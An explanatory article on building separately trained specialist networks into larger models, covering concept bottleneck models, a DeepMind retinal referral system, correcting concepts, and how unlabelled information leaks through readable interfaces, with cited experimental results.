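# Building Separately Trained Specialist Models into Larger Neural Networks, and Whether This Makes Decisions Easier to Explain

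## What it means to build a specialist model into a larger network

Some deep learning systems contain a part that developers trained separately on one subject before connecting it to the rest. A hospital's system for sorting eye patients might include a network that only maps the tissues in a scan. A general language model might draw on a smaller one trained only on computer code. Engineers build this way so they can reuse the part elsewhere or replace it with a better one without starting again. Some researchers also expect it to make the system's decisions easier to explain, because a person can inspect the specialised part's output and follow the reasoning on that subject from there. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on how the parts connect.

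### Networks, and why their decisions are hard to explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, its weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and puts out another list, such as a probability for each possible diagnosis. In between it works through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sums, for instance replacing every negative sum with zero. For an input x and a network of n layers, the computation runs

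h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), … , y = fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

where each f is a layer and y is the output. Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, treat this chain as the simplest case, since real networks also branch and a single layer often contains smaller functions. The intermediate lists h are hidden vectors. They represent the input at successive stages, but their entries have no fixed human meaning. The weights add up fast: an image of 100 by 100 pixels that feeds a first layer of 500 sums already needs five million.

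A program sets these weights during training. It runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Developers can freeze some weights, which means holding them fixed while the others change. In end-to-end training, they instead adjust all parts together on the final task alone, with no separate target for each part. If a network learns eye referrals this way, training measures only the error in its referrals, so no layer has to represent fluid, scarring, or anything else an ophthalmologist would name.

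People can inspect every number in the resulting system, but few of the numbers mean anything to them. Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, call such systems opaque, meaning that one cannot easily extract a chain of reasons that a human could follow. In *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, David Gunning, who managed a programme on explainable AI at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), attributes this difficulty to the way the network breaks a problem up across millions of nodes, each of which handles a fragment.

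Examining neurons one at a time does not help much, because a single neuron often contributes to several unrelated functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied vision models, language models and small recurrent networks, and found that functions with overlapping neurons can often be separated cleanly by looking at combinations of neurons. But an analyst has to find those combinations first, and they are unlabelled. Ruder and colleagues also cite 2021 experiments by Csordás and others in which ordinary networks tended not to reuse the same internal part for similar subtasks. Designers who want a part with a known function therefore have a reason to build it in themselves.

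### Specialist, host, interface and message

Suppose a hospital wants a system that takes a three-dimensional scan of the back of the eye and recommends how urgently the patient should see a doctor. Its developers first train a network to label each point of the scan as healthy retina, fluid, scar tissue and so on, using scans that experts have labeled by hand. This network is the specialist, a model trained separately on one subject or subtask and then built into something larger. The developers then train a second network that takes the tissue map and outputs a referral. This is the host network, the larger network that receives a specialist's output and produces the final decision. De Fauw and colleagues built a real system for retinal disease along these lines.

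The point where the specialist's output enters the host is the interface, a term that also covers the form the output takes. What crosses the interface for one particular scan is the message. If s stands for the specialist and g for the host, then

m = s(x), y = g(m)

where m is the message. The form of m matters a great deal. It can consist of labels, as in the tissue map. It can consist of words, as when a language model puts a question to another model and gets a sentence back. Or it can be a hidden vector, in which case a person who intercepts it sees a few thousand unlabelled numbers. Van Harmelen and ten Teije, who drew up a small library of design patterns and checked it against more than fifty research papers, included a pattern in which one learned part turns raw perception into symbols and a second learned part works from those. They give opacity as a major motive for having a learned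 part output symbols at all, since symbols are better material for an explanation.

Many hosts also receive the original input, so that y = g(m, x). The host then has a bypass, meaning that it can reach a decision without using the specialist's message. Developers often want a bypass because a tissue map leaves out some of the information in the scan.

They also have to choose whether to freeze the specialist after connecting it. If they freeze it, it keeps producing the maps they tested. If they continue training the whole network, the specialist's weights shift to suit the referral task, and its output may drift away from what its label describes. Later training can therefore undo what the separate training achieved.

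A specialist is one kind of module. Ruder and colleagues describe modularity as a correspondence between tightly connected components and the functions they perform. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any part with its own boundary and an intended function, which it may not actually perform. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) notes that a network can consist of separate modules and still spread the relevant information redundantly among them. A familiar example from large language models is the mixture of experts, a layer with several parallel subnetworks, only a few of which process each word or word fragment. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), developers typically tune these "experts" to share the workload evenly, with little regard to whether each has a meaning.

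### Ensembles, adapters, merged models and added explanations

People easily confuse a built-in specialist with several other ways of combining or extending models. One is an ensemble, a group of models that all do the same task and then vote or average their outputs, such as five networks that each recommend a referral for the same scan. Disagreement within an ensemble is useful. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) describes a method that answers "unclear" when the members differ and passes the case to a human. But five votes for "urgent" don't explain the recommendation any better than one does. A specialist answers a different question from the host network's, and its answer can serve as a premise for the host's decision.

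Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples. Fine-tuning a general image network on eye scans produces a single network that handles them better, with the new skill spread through the old weights. Adapters are small sets of extra layers that a developer inserts into a frozen model and trains for a new task. They stay separate from the original weights, so the developer can remove them later.

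Adapters resemble specialist models in some uses. Ruder and colleagues describe how researchers trained one module for the Guaraní language and another for dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence govern which), then combined them because no one had annotated Guaraní sentences for parsing. Each module had its own subject, but neither was a model in its own right, because an adapter transforms the hidden vectors of the network it sits in and cannot work without that network. The tissue mapper, by contrast, produces a map that a doctor could check without running the host network.

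Merging is at the other extreme. A developer combines the weights of two trained networks of the same shape, θ_A and θ_B, in the simplest case by averaging them to get θ = ½θ_A + ½θ_B. Ruder's *Modular Deep Learning*, a shorter online overview with the same title as the survey, links the success of merging to conditions such as a shared starting point for both networks. The merged model may well have the skills of both, but it has no interface between them, so there is no message from one to the other that a person could observe, even if one was a specialist in eye tissue.

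Explanation methods added after training leave the deciding network unchanged. One method traces back through the network to highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Gunning's example in the AFCEA article is a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies until this highlighting showed that it was responding to snow, which appeared in all the wolf pictures and none of the husky ones. Another method trains a second network to generate explanations of the first. A third fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to the original's behaviour, though Gunning concedes that the simpler model may not match the algorithm inside. These methods can be very informative, but removing them would not change any decision. A specialist built into the network, by contrast, is meant to produce an output that the network uses in making its decision.

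### Where the hope came from

DARPA, which funds research for the US military, issued its call for proposals on explainable AI in August 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016) notes that early AI programs reasoned over symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their inference steps, but were brittle and expensive to build. Machine learning systems worked better, but their decisions were harder to explain. DARPA wanted systems that performed well and could also be explained to users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue a lead that an algorithm has flagged. In slides for prospective bidders, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed questions such a user would ask, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

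The call sketched three strategies. Deep explanation would modify deep learning so that networks learn more explainable features. Interpretable models would use techniques whose structure is easier to understand from the start, such as lists of rules. Model induction would treat any existing model as a black box and infer an approximate, explainable one from its behaviour. Modular design falls under deep explanation, but the closest the 2016 description of that strategy came to it was listing the arrangement of layers among the choices engineers might adjust. The phrase "modular networks" appears a year later in Gunning's progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), alongside attention mechanisms, feature identification and networks that learn to explain. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, planned to use neural module networks, which assemble small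 networks into a larger one to suit each question. The AFCEA article describes the aim as a library of small labelled networks that would let a system explain what it is doing.

All this describes a plan, and a funding agency's list of promising directions is weak evidence that any of them works. The Berkeley approach also has an important difference from the eye-scan design. Luthra (2026) points out in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* that systems of this type are often trained end to end, so a module may be labeled with the function its designers intended without having been trained separately for it.

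The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, reached a similar idea through its work on AI safety. Richard Mallah, who wrote the institute's survey as input for a January 2017 conference, says that systems joining disparate components through an "explicit semantic interlingua", a shared language of meanings, can benefit interpretability. He later adds that conceptual structure can make machine learning easier to interpret. Each remark is a single sentence in a long catalogue of research topics. Both concern components that exchange explicit meanings, so they don't support the same claim about a specialist that passes its host a hidden vector.

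Later claims about explainability are bolder. Luthra proposes a system of independently trained experts for speech, images and text, and claims that developers can inspect and debug each expert's output separately. However, the experts send hidden representations into a shared space, and these are the hardest kind of output to inspect. The accompanying experiment found that dividing a language model's internal features by subject made those features more stable. It did not test whether anyone could debug an expert or explain a decision.

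### The claim as an argument

Proponents usually say that the system's reasoning on a subject is explicit because it has a specialist for that subject. Stated in full, this argument needs four premises.

1. The specialist does its subject and only that.
2. Its message is readable, and carries no information beyond what its label states.
3. The host's decision depends on the message.
4. A person can use the message to understand, predict or correct the decision.

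If all four hold, a person who reads the message has a true and useful account of how the subject affected the decision. For example, when the specialist outputs "fluid under the retina, 0.30 cubic millimetres" for a patient and the host outputs "urgent", a doctor who sees both concludes that the fluid made the case urgent.

Now suppose that most of the training scans with fluid came from one make of scanner, and that the specialist responds partly to the grain of that scanner's images. If the patient has no fluid, the doctor's explanation names the wrong cause, and premise 1 fails in the same way the wolf classifier did.

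Or suppose the fluid is real, but joint training has made the specialist's later decimal places track something else, such as a small haemorrhage, and the host has come to rely on those digits. The host is then responding to bleeding when the doctor sees only a volume of fluid. This is leakage, which is information that passes through the interface but isn't covered by the label. It makes premise 2 false even though the number on the screen is roughly correct.

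Premise 3 fails if the host also receives the raw scan and outputs "urgent" because of a tear at the edge of the retina. An engineer could set the fluid reading to zero without changing the referral, so the message, though accurate and readable, played no part in the decision. Researchers would call the doctor's explanation unfaithful because it does not match how the system produced its output.

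The fourth premise is that the doctor can use the explanation. Even if the first three hold, a true explanation is no use to a doctor who still cannot tell whether 0.20 cubic millimetres would have been urgent too, or whether erasing a false patch of fluid from the map would change the referral. DARPA included this premise in its programme from the start. It ranked the abilities it wanted in its call, from explaining single decisions, through conveying a system's strengths and weaknesses, up to letting users correct mistakes. It thought this last ability was beyond most techniques of the day. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, insist that explanations must be shown to work for people, and describe experiments in which users do a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none.

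The premises are independent, so each needs its own evidence. Developers often report how accurate a specialist is on its own subject, which is evidence about premise 1 but doesn't show whether the host uses the specialist at all. Even when the argument succeeds, the explanation is limited. The doctor learns that fluid drove the referral, but not why the specialist detected fluid in those pixels or how the host turned a volume into a degree of urgency. Explaining those steps would require understanding the inner workings of both networks.

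A developer can protect the second and third premises by narrowing the message and closing the bypass, but both steps withhold information from the host that might have improved its decisions. In its call, DARPA assumed an inherent tension between predictive accuracy and explainability. The well-known chart in Gunning's slides places deep learning high on accuracy and decision trees high on explainability, but it is labeled "notional", meaning that it shows an expectation rather than measurements.

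## Specialists that report named quantities

Researchers have since measured how much making the message readable reduces accuracy. In the simplest designs, the host receives only quantities that people have named and has no direct access to the original input. Its decision therefore has to depend on the message, although any single item may have no effect.

### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

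*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the AI laboratory DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its input is an optical coherence tomography scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made from reflected infrared light. Moorfields uses these scans to decide whether a new patient needs an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or only observation.

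The specialist's tissue map has 15 classes, including a few for image faults, such as the gap a blink leaves. Outlining tissue by hand is slow, so ophthalmologists outlined only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 training scans. This took about as much work as outlining 21 scans in full but covered far more patients.

The team then ran the trained specialist over 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and trained the host on the resulting maps, paired with each patient's diagnoses and correct referral. The host receives a single tissue class for each point, without the scan or the probabilities from which the specialist chose that class. It outputs a probability for each of the four referrals and for ten further labels such as macular oedema. The team used five copies of each network and averaged the 25 resulting predictions. The five maps can differ where the image is ambiguous, and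 a doctor can see this by paging through them.

The team tested the system on 997 new patients, working out the correct referrals from their later clinical records. The system got 55 wrong, an error rate of 5.5%. Eight clinicians at the hospital judged the same scans. The best two, both retina specialists, had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's. The other six did significantly worse, with rates between 10% and 24.1%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*. When the clinicians could also consult a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system never put an urgent patient in the observation-only group.

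To test whether using the tissue map reduced accuracy, the team trained a comparison network end to end, from the raw scan straight to the referral, on the same 14,884 cases. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so the map caused no measurable loss of accuracy here. This is probably largely because the team chose the map's classes to distinguish every diagnosis relevant to the referral. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the map may lack information needed for other diagnoses. They suggest allowing several labels per point, or adding channels for continuous features such as inflammation, though either would make the map harder to check by eye.

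The team also tested the system on scans of 116 patients from the hospital's second most common machine, which comes from another manufacturer and produces images with higher contrast. The error rate rose to 46.6%. The cause was visible in the maps. The specialist had marked unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina, and its five copies produced strongly different maps. The team outlined tissue in 152 scans from the new machine, retrained the specialist on these and the original 877, and left the host's weights unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients, with no new referral labels. For a third make of scanner, retraining the specialist with only six outlined scans cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

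This repair is better evidence of the map's value as an explanation than the headline accuracy is. Improving the maps alone restored the referrals, so the fault must have been in the maps, and a doctor looking at them would have found it there. A user of the end-to-end network would have had only a series of bad referrals as evidence.

The second half of the system stays opaque because the host uses its own deep network to process a map of about 4.5 million points. However, the system diagnoses two conditions, drusen (deposits under the retina) and epiretinal membrane (a film on the retina's surface), directly from the volume of that tissue in the map. Studies with human users would need to test whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see the maps.

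### Concept bottleneck models

A much shorter message is easier to take in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the general design its name and cite the retinal system as a recent example. A concept model g maps the input x to a list of k numbers, one for each concept that people have named in advance. A label model f maps the list to the answer:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

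Here g is the specialist, f is the host, and the hats mark predictions of the true concepts c and the true answer y. If x is a knee X-ray, ĉ might hold ten numbers for signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and ŷ might be the predicted severity of the arthritis.

Training requires examples labelled with both c and y. L_C measures the error on one concept, and L_Y measures the error on the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, where i indexes the training examples and j indexes the concepts.

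- **Independent:** choose g to minimise Σᵢⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ), and separately choose f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ). The host learns from the true concepts, and meets the specialist's predictions only when the system goes into use.
- **Sequential:** choose g in the same way and freeze it, then choose f to minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). The host learns from the specialist's predictions, mistakes included. De Fauw and colleagues trained the retinal system like this.
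- **Joint:** choose f and g together to minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)].

In joint training, λ sets how heavily concept errors count. When λ is near zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training, and the numbers no longer reliably measure the concepts they are named after. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Only the independent and sequential schemes produce a separately trained specialist in the strict sense.

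Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to grade knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 observations and ten signs that radiologists had scored. The second was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the error on the answer and on the concepts. Knee errors are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

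| Training | Knee severity | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| End to end, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

An end-to-end network has no concept outputs, so for the last row the researchers fitted simple formulas after training to recover each concept from the network's hidden vectors. The recovered concepts were clearly less accurate than those a bottleneck outputs, which supports building the concepts in rather than looking for them later.

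The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task and may have raised it slightly. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points under joint training and by more than 6 under the schemes that train the specialist separately. This is probably because radiologists use these same signs to grade knees, whereas the 112 bird attributes do not capture every difference between sparrow species. Joint training can recover some of the lost accuracy because it lets g change the concepts to improve f's predictions.

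A short theoretical result helps explain the knee figures. Koh and colleagues analyse a case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d input numbers and the answer is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. They compare excess error, meaning error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. With very many training examples, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's excess error to that of a direct model is at most

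((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the answer and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. Take 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, with a noise variance of 1 in the answer and 0.1 in the concepts. The bound is then (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or one tenth. Few and clean concepts save the model from having to learn from noisy answers alone. In line with this, the sequential knee model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the end-to-end one. But the analysis assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts, which is exactly what seems to fail for birds.

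Another experiment helps show whether the specialist relies only on its subject. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network had a species error of 62.7%, and the bottleneck models had errors between 48% and 50%. Several species share black wings, so the concept model is trained on black wings against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting them. Changing the backgrounds still affected the concept model. Its concept error was about 7%, twice the figure for the ordinary photographs.

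### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck also lets a person change the message and recompute the answer, which Koh and colleagues call intervention. Suppose a host grades a knee by a simple formula from three signs, each scored from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.1 × sclerosis

For one X-ray the specialist reports narrowing 2, bone spurs 2 and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) 1, so the severity is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.1. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets that value to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.3. The radiologist has corrected the grade and learned that the spur accounted for 0.8 of it. Koh and colleagues' knee host was a small three-layer network, so its concepts had no fixed weights, but the answer can be recomputed in the same way.

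They tested this with a program that stood in for the radiologist and replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of attributes. The researchers call the bird results optimistic because the test assumes an expert who never misjudges an attribute.

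Corrections can also increase a model's error. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its concepts with the true ones slightly raised its error, since its predicted values no longer matched the concepts they were named for. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction and best after all ten concepts were corrected. An invented example shows why. Suppose the specialist regularly scores bone spurs as 1 when the true score is 2. A host trained on those reports will compensate by using a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and its grades will be right. If a radiologist corrects the 1 to a 2, the spur's contribution rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and the grade is too high. A host trained on true scores uses the weight 0.4, so its grade is too low before the correction and correct afterwards.

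High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that corrections will work. Replacing the small knee network with a plain linear formula didn't change concept accuracy but made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not say why. The sequential and joint bird models also posed a practical problem because the host received open-ended scores instead of a yes or no, so the researchers had to pick an artificial score to stand for "yes". When they passed probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections to the joint model worked better, but its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

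An intervention changes the specialist's report, not the patient's knee. Swelling might help a model predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause the disease. The radiologist in the example can conclude that the system would have given a lower grade if it had detected no spur, but the intervention doesn't show whether removing a real spur would help the patient.

### Where the concept labels come from

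Someone has to label the concepts in the training data, and even expert labels involve compromises. The knee study recorded 18 signs, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and using them lowered accuracy. A single radiologist had scored most of the others. For participants who never showed clear arthritis, nobody had scored most signs, so the researchers entered zeros.

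Crowdworkers labeled the birds and disagreed over details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so every crow in the training data is labeled with the attributes of a typical crow. This removes noise, but the labels now describe the species and may be wrong for a juvenile in a particular photograph.

Newer methods get both the concepts and their values from other models. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a common method for images. A language model proposes phrases that describe each class. A separate model, trained on captioned images, converts each phrase and each image into a vector in a shared space, and the similarity between the two vectors becomes the concept's value. This requires no human annotation, but a similarity score is weaker evidence than a radiologist's reading.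 Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that existing methods treat all machine-made labels as equally reliable. They measure each label's uncertainty, with statistical guarantees that do not depend on how the data are distributed, and account for it when training the bottleneck.

Labelling a large collection of texts for many concepts can be impractical even for a machine. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculate that labelling 560,000 texts for 476 concepts would take more than 266 million queries to a language model. They used ChatGPT only to write the list of concepts. A small model that turns sentences into vectors then scored how well each text matched each concept, which took about 1.6 hours. They used these scores to train a layer with one neuron per concept on top of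 an existing language model, and then trained a linear formula that calculates the answer from the concepts.

On four classification tasks, the resulting model's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and slightly higher on two. But this depended on a somewhat suspect correction step. ChatGPT had written a separate list of concepts for each class, and during training Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero if it came from the list for an incorrect class. For example, if "Overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about prices scores zero for it. The concept labels therefore partly record the correct class. The step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but one would expect a gain whether or not it made the concept labels more accurate.

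When Sun and colleagues switched off the "Overpriced" neuron, the model's classification of 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews in the test set changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews (79%) complained of high prices. This is good evidence that the neuron affects decisions and that its name is mostly right. In the other 21%, either the checking model missed the complaint or the neuron was responding to something else, which would be leakage.

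### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Few subjects come with a complete list of relevant concepts, so Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct connection from the input to the answer. This bypass undermines interventions, because the host may still detect a bone spur in the X-ray after a radiologist deletes it from the message. They suggested an adversarial penalty that would train the bypass to carry no information about the listed concepts.

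Sun and colleagues applied this idea to text generation, where a list of topics cannot determine the next word, so they placed unnamed neurons beside the named ones. They trained a small classifier to recover the concepts from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make it fail. They then forced one concept to a high value and checked whether the generated text matched it. Across four datasets, it did 76% to 95% of the time, compared with 21% to 69% without this adversarial training. The named neurons detected concepts just as accurately without it but had much less influence on the host's output, so measuring detection accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The concept lists were small and came from the datasets' own categories, such as four kinds of news.

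Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a far more ambitious attempt, a language model with eight billion weights. It has about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 "discovered" ones that it forms during training, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. The company built an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text with the named concepts. Just before the model predicts a token, it splits its hidden vector h into three parts:

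h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ and û are weighted sums of the vectors for the named and discovered concepts, respectively, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The model's last step is linear, so the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If "goal" scores 7.0, the named concepts might contribute 4.5, the discovered concepts 2.0 and the residual 0.5. The 4.5 can be divided further among individual concepts such as football.

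Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the concept module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as the training run grows. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a much smaller loss than the older view of a steep trade-off would suggest, but the design also gives up less. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up to the original hidden vector, and the final step loses no information. Steerling-8B is a bottleneck only to the extent that training makes its predictions depend on the named part. Guide Labs encourages this by randomly blanking ε during training and by penalising overlap between the named and discovered parts.

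The exact arithmetic also covers only the final step. It gives the share of a token's score that came from "football", but it doesn't explain why that concept was active, which depends on the many layers below. Guide Labs trained the concept module together with the rest of the model, so it is not a separately trained specialist.

The discovered concepts get their names afterwards, from the words whose scores they raise most. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) goes further, with a text classifier that learns all its concepts itself and exposes them at several layers, so nobody has to label concepts or list them all in advance. But someone has to work out what each number means after training, and the name they choose may cover only part of what the number represents.

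## Information that crosses the interface unlabelled

A number the specialist reports can closely match the concept it is named after and still carry other information that the host uses. Research published in 2021 and 2022 showed that this leakage arises easily in concept bottlenecks, even when developers train the specialist separately and freeze it.

### Two birds and a second decimal

Leakage is the information about the answer that a message carries beyond the true values of the quantities it names. Information theory expresses this through entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. For an answer y, true concept values c and reported values ĉ, the leakage is the conditional mutual information

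I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the true concept values. The second is the uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the message. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) both use this formula.

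Suppose two equally common bird species agree on every yes-or-no concept in a list, including black wings. The true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the species. Now suppose the specialist reports a probability of 0.97 for black wings whenever it processes species A, and 0.94 for species B. Both figures round to "yes", so a test of concept accuracy finds no fault. But a host can compute

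score = 200 × (reported probability − 0.955)

which gives +3 for A and −3 for B. Through the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, these become a 95% and a 5% chance of species A. The message settles the species completely, so the second entropy is zero and the leakage is one bit. An observer sees "black wings: 97%" and concludes that wing colour decided the matter, although both species have black wings.

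Corrections also go wrong. If an ornithologist confirms the black wings by setting the value to 1, the score becomes +9 and the host classifies every bird as species A. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example in which a host can tell cats from dogs by comparing the probabilities of "fur" and "tail".

### Why joint training encourages leakage

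In joint training, the host's errors also adjust the specialist, so the specialist can learn a code like the one above if it lowers the total error. Under a standard measure, reporting p for a concept that is present gives an error of −ln p. Reporting 0.97 for every bird gives an error of 0.030 per photograph, while reporting 0.97 for half the birds and 0.94 for the rest gives an average of 0.046. This adds 0.016 to the concept error but reduces the species error from 0.69, the value for a pure guess, to about 0.05. The code therefore lowers the total error unless λ, the weight on concept errors, exceeds about 40. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model used a λ of 0.01.

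Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' study. They trained bottlenecks whose message contained only one of the ten signs, and compared each with a model that received the radiologist's true score for that sign. If the message carried only information about the sign, it should have predicted severity no better than the true score did. Averaged over the ten signs, the error on the severity grade was 0.69 with the true score but 0.47 with the joint bottleneck. The joint model's error with all ten signs was 0.42, so a single number meant to describe one sign predicted severity almost as well as all ten.

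Separately trained specialists came much closer to the limit. The average error was 0.68 with independent training, where the host learns from true concepts, and 0.64 with sequential training, where it learns from the frozen specialist's outputs. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that achieves the aims of concept bottlenecks. They also mapped which pixels influenced each bird concept, and found that "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird under both joint and independent training. This evidence is weaker because they suspect that such mapping methods may not suit bottlenecks.

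### Why a frozen specialist can still leak

The sequential models' slight advantage over the true scores hints at a second source of leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, isolated it in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The host's task was to classify each digit as odd or even. The specialist output two probabilities, that the digit was a four and that it was a five, but the researchers had removed every four and five from the data. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so a host given the true values could only guess and would be right half the time. The researchers trained the specialist without reference to odd and even, froze it, and then trained the host on its probabilities. The host was right 69% of the time.

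A probability of this kind depends on how far an input lies from the specialist's boundary between "yes" and "no". A seven and a zero are both clearly not fours, but they can lie at different distances from the boundary and so get different small probabilities. The specialist's outputs therefore preserve some of the layout of the data, even though nobody trained it to encode the answer, and a host that trains on those outputs can learn to use this information.

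Concepts can give the host useful information even if they have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each plane it fell on. With 10 such concepts, a host identified even digits with 73.3% accuracy from the yes-or-no labels and 82.7% from the specialist's probabilities. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78.3% and 92.4%, compared with 99% for a network that received the pixels. A host's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant.

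*Concept Flow Models* (2026) states the problem mathematically for concepts scored by similarity between vectors. If an image's vector has d entries and a linear formula can separate the classes, a number of random concepts proportional to d will almost certainly preserve that separation. For example, if the vector has 512 entries, its similarities to 512 random directions form 512 equations in 512 unknowns, which a host can in effect solve to recover the image vector. Long lists of machine-scored concepts are therefore barely a bottleneck. The paper proposes a hierarchy of smaller decisions, each with its own few concepts, so that no decision has access to the whole list.

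### Yes-or-no messages

Rounding each probability to yes or no removes the information encoded in its decimals. Researchers call the rounded messages hard and messages made of probabilities soft. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reported high accuracy with soft messages and accuracy near the expected 50% with hard ones, on artificial datasets whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer.

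Havasi and colleagues compared the two on the 200 bird species, with all 112 concepts available. For their hard models, they trained the specialist and the host separately on true concept values. To classify a photograph, they drew 200 lists of yes-or-no concept values from the specialist's probabilities and averaged the host's answers. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which each model got every concept right, and the percentage for which it got the species right.

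| Message and training | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the fourth row almost never reported a fully correct list, yet it identified the right species four times out of five, so its host must have been using the reports as something other than what their labels described. Hard messages lowered accuracy by about three percentage points compared with the best soft model. This comparison slightly favours hard messages, because the hard models had a two-layer host and the soft models had only a linear formula.

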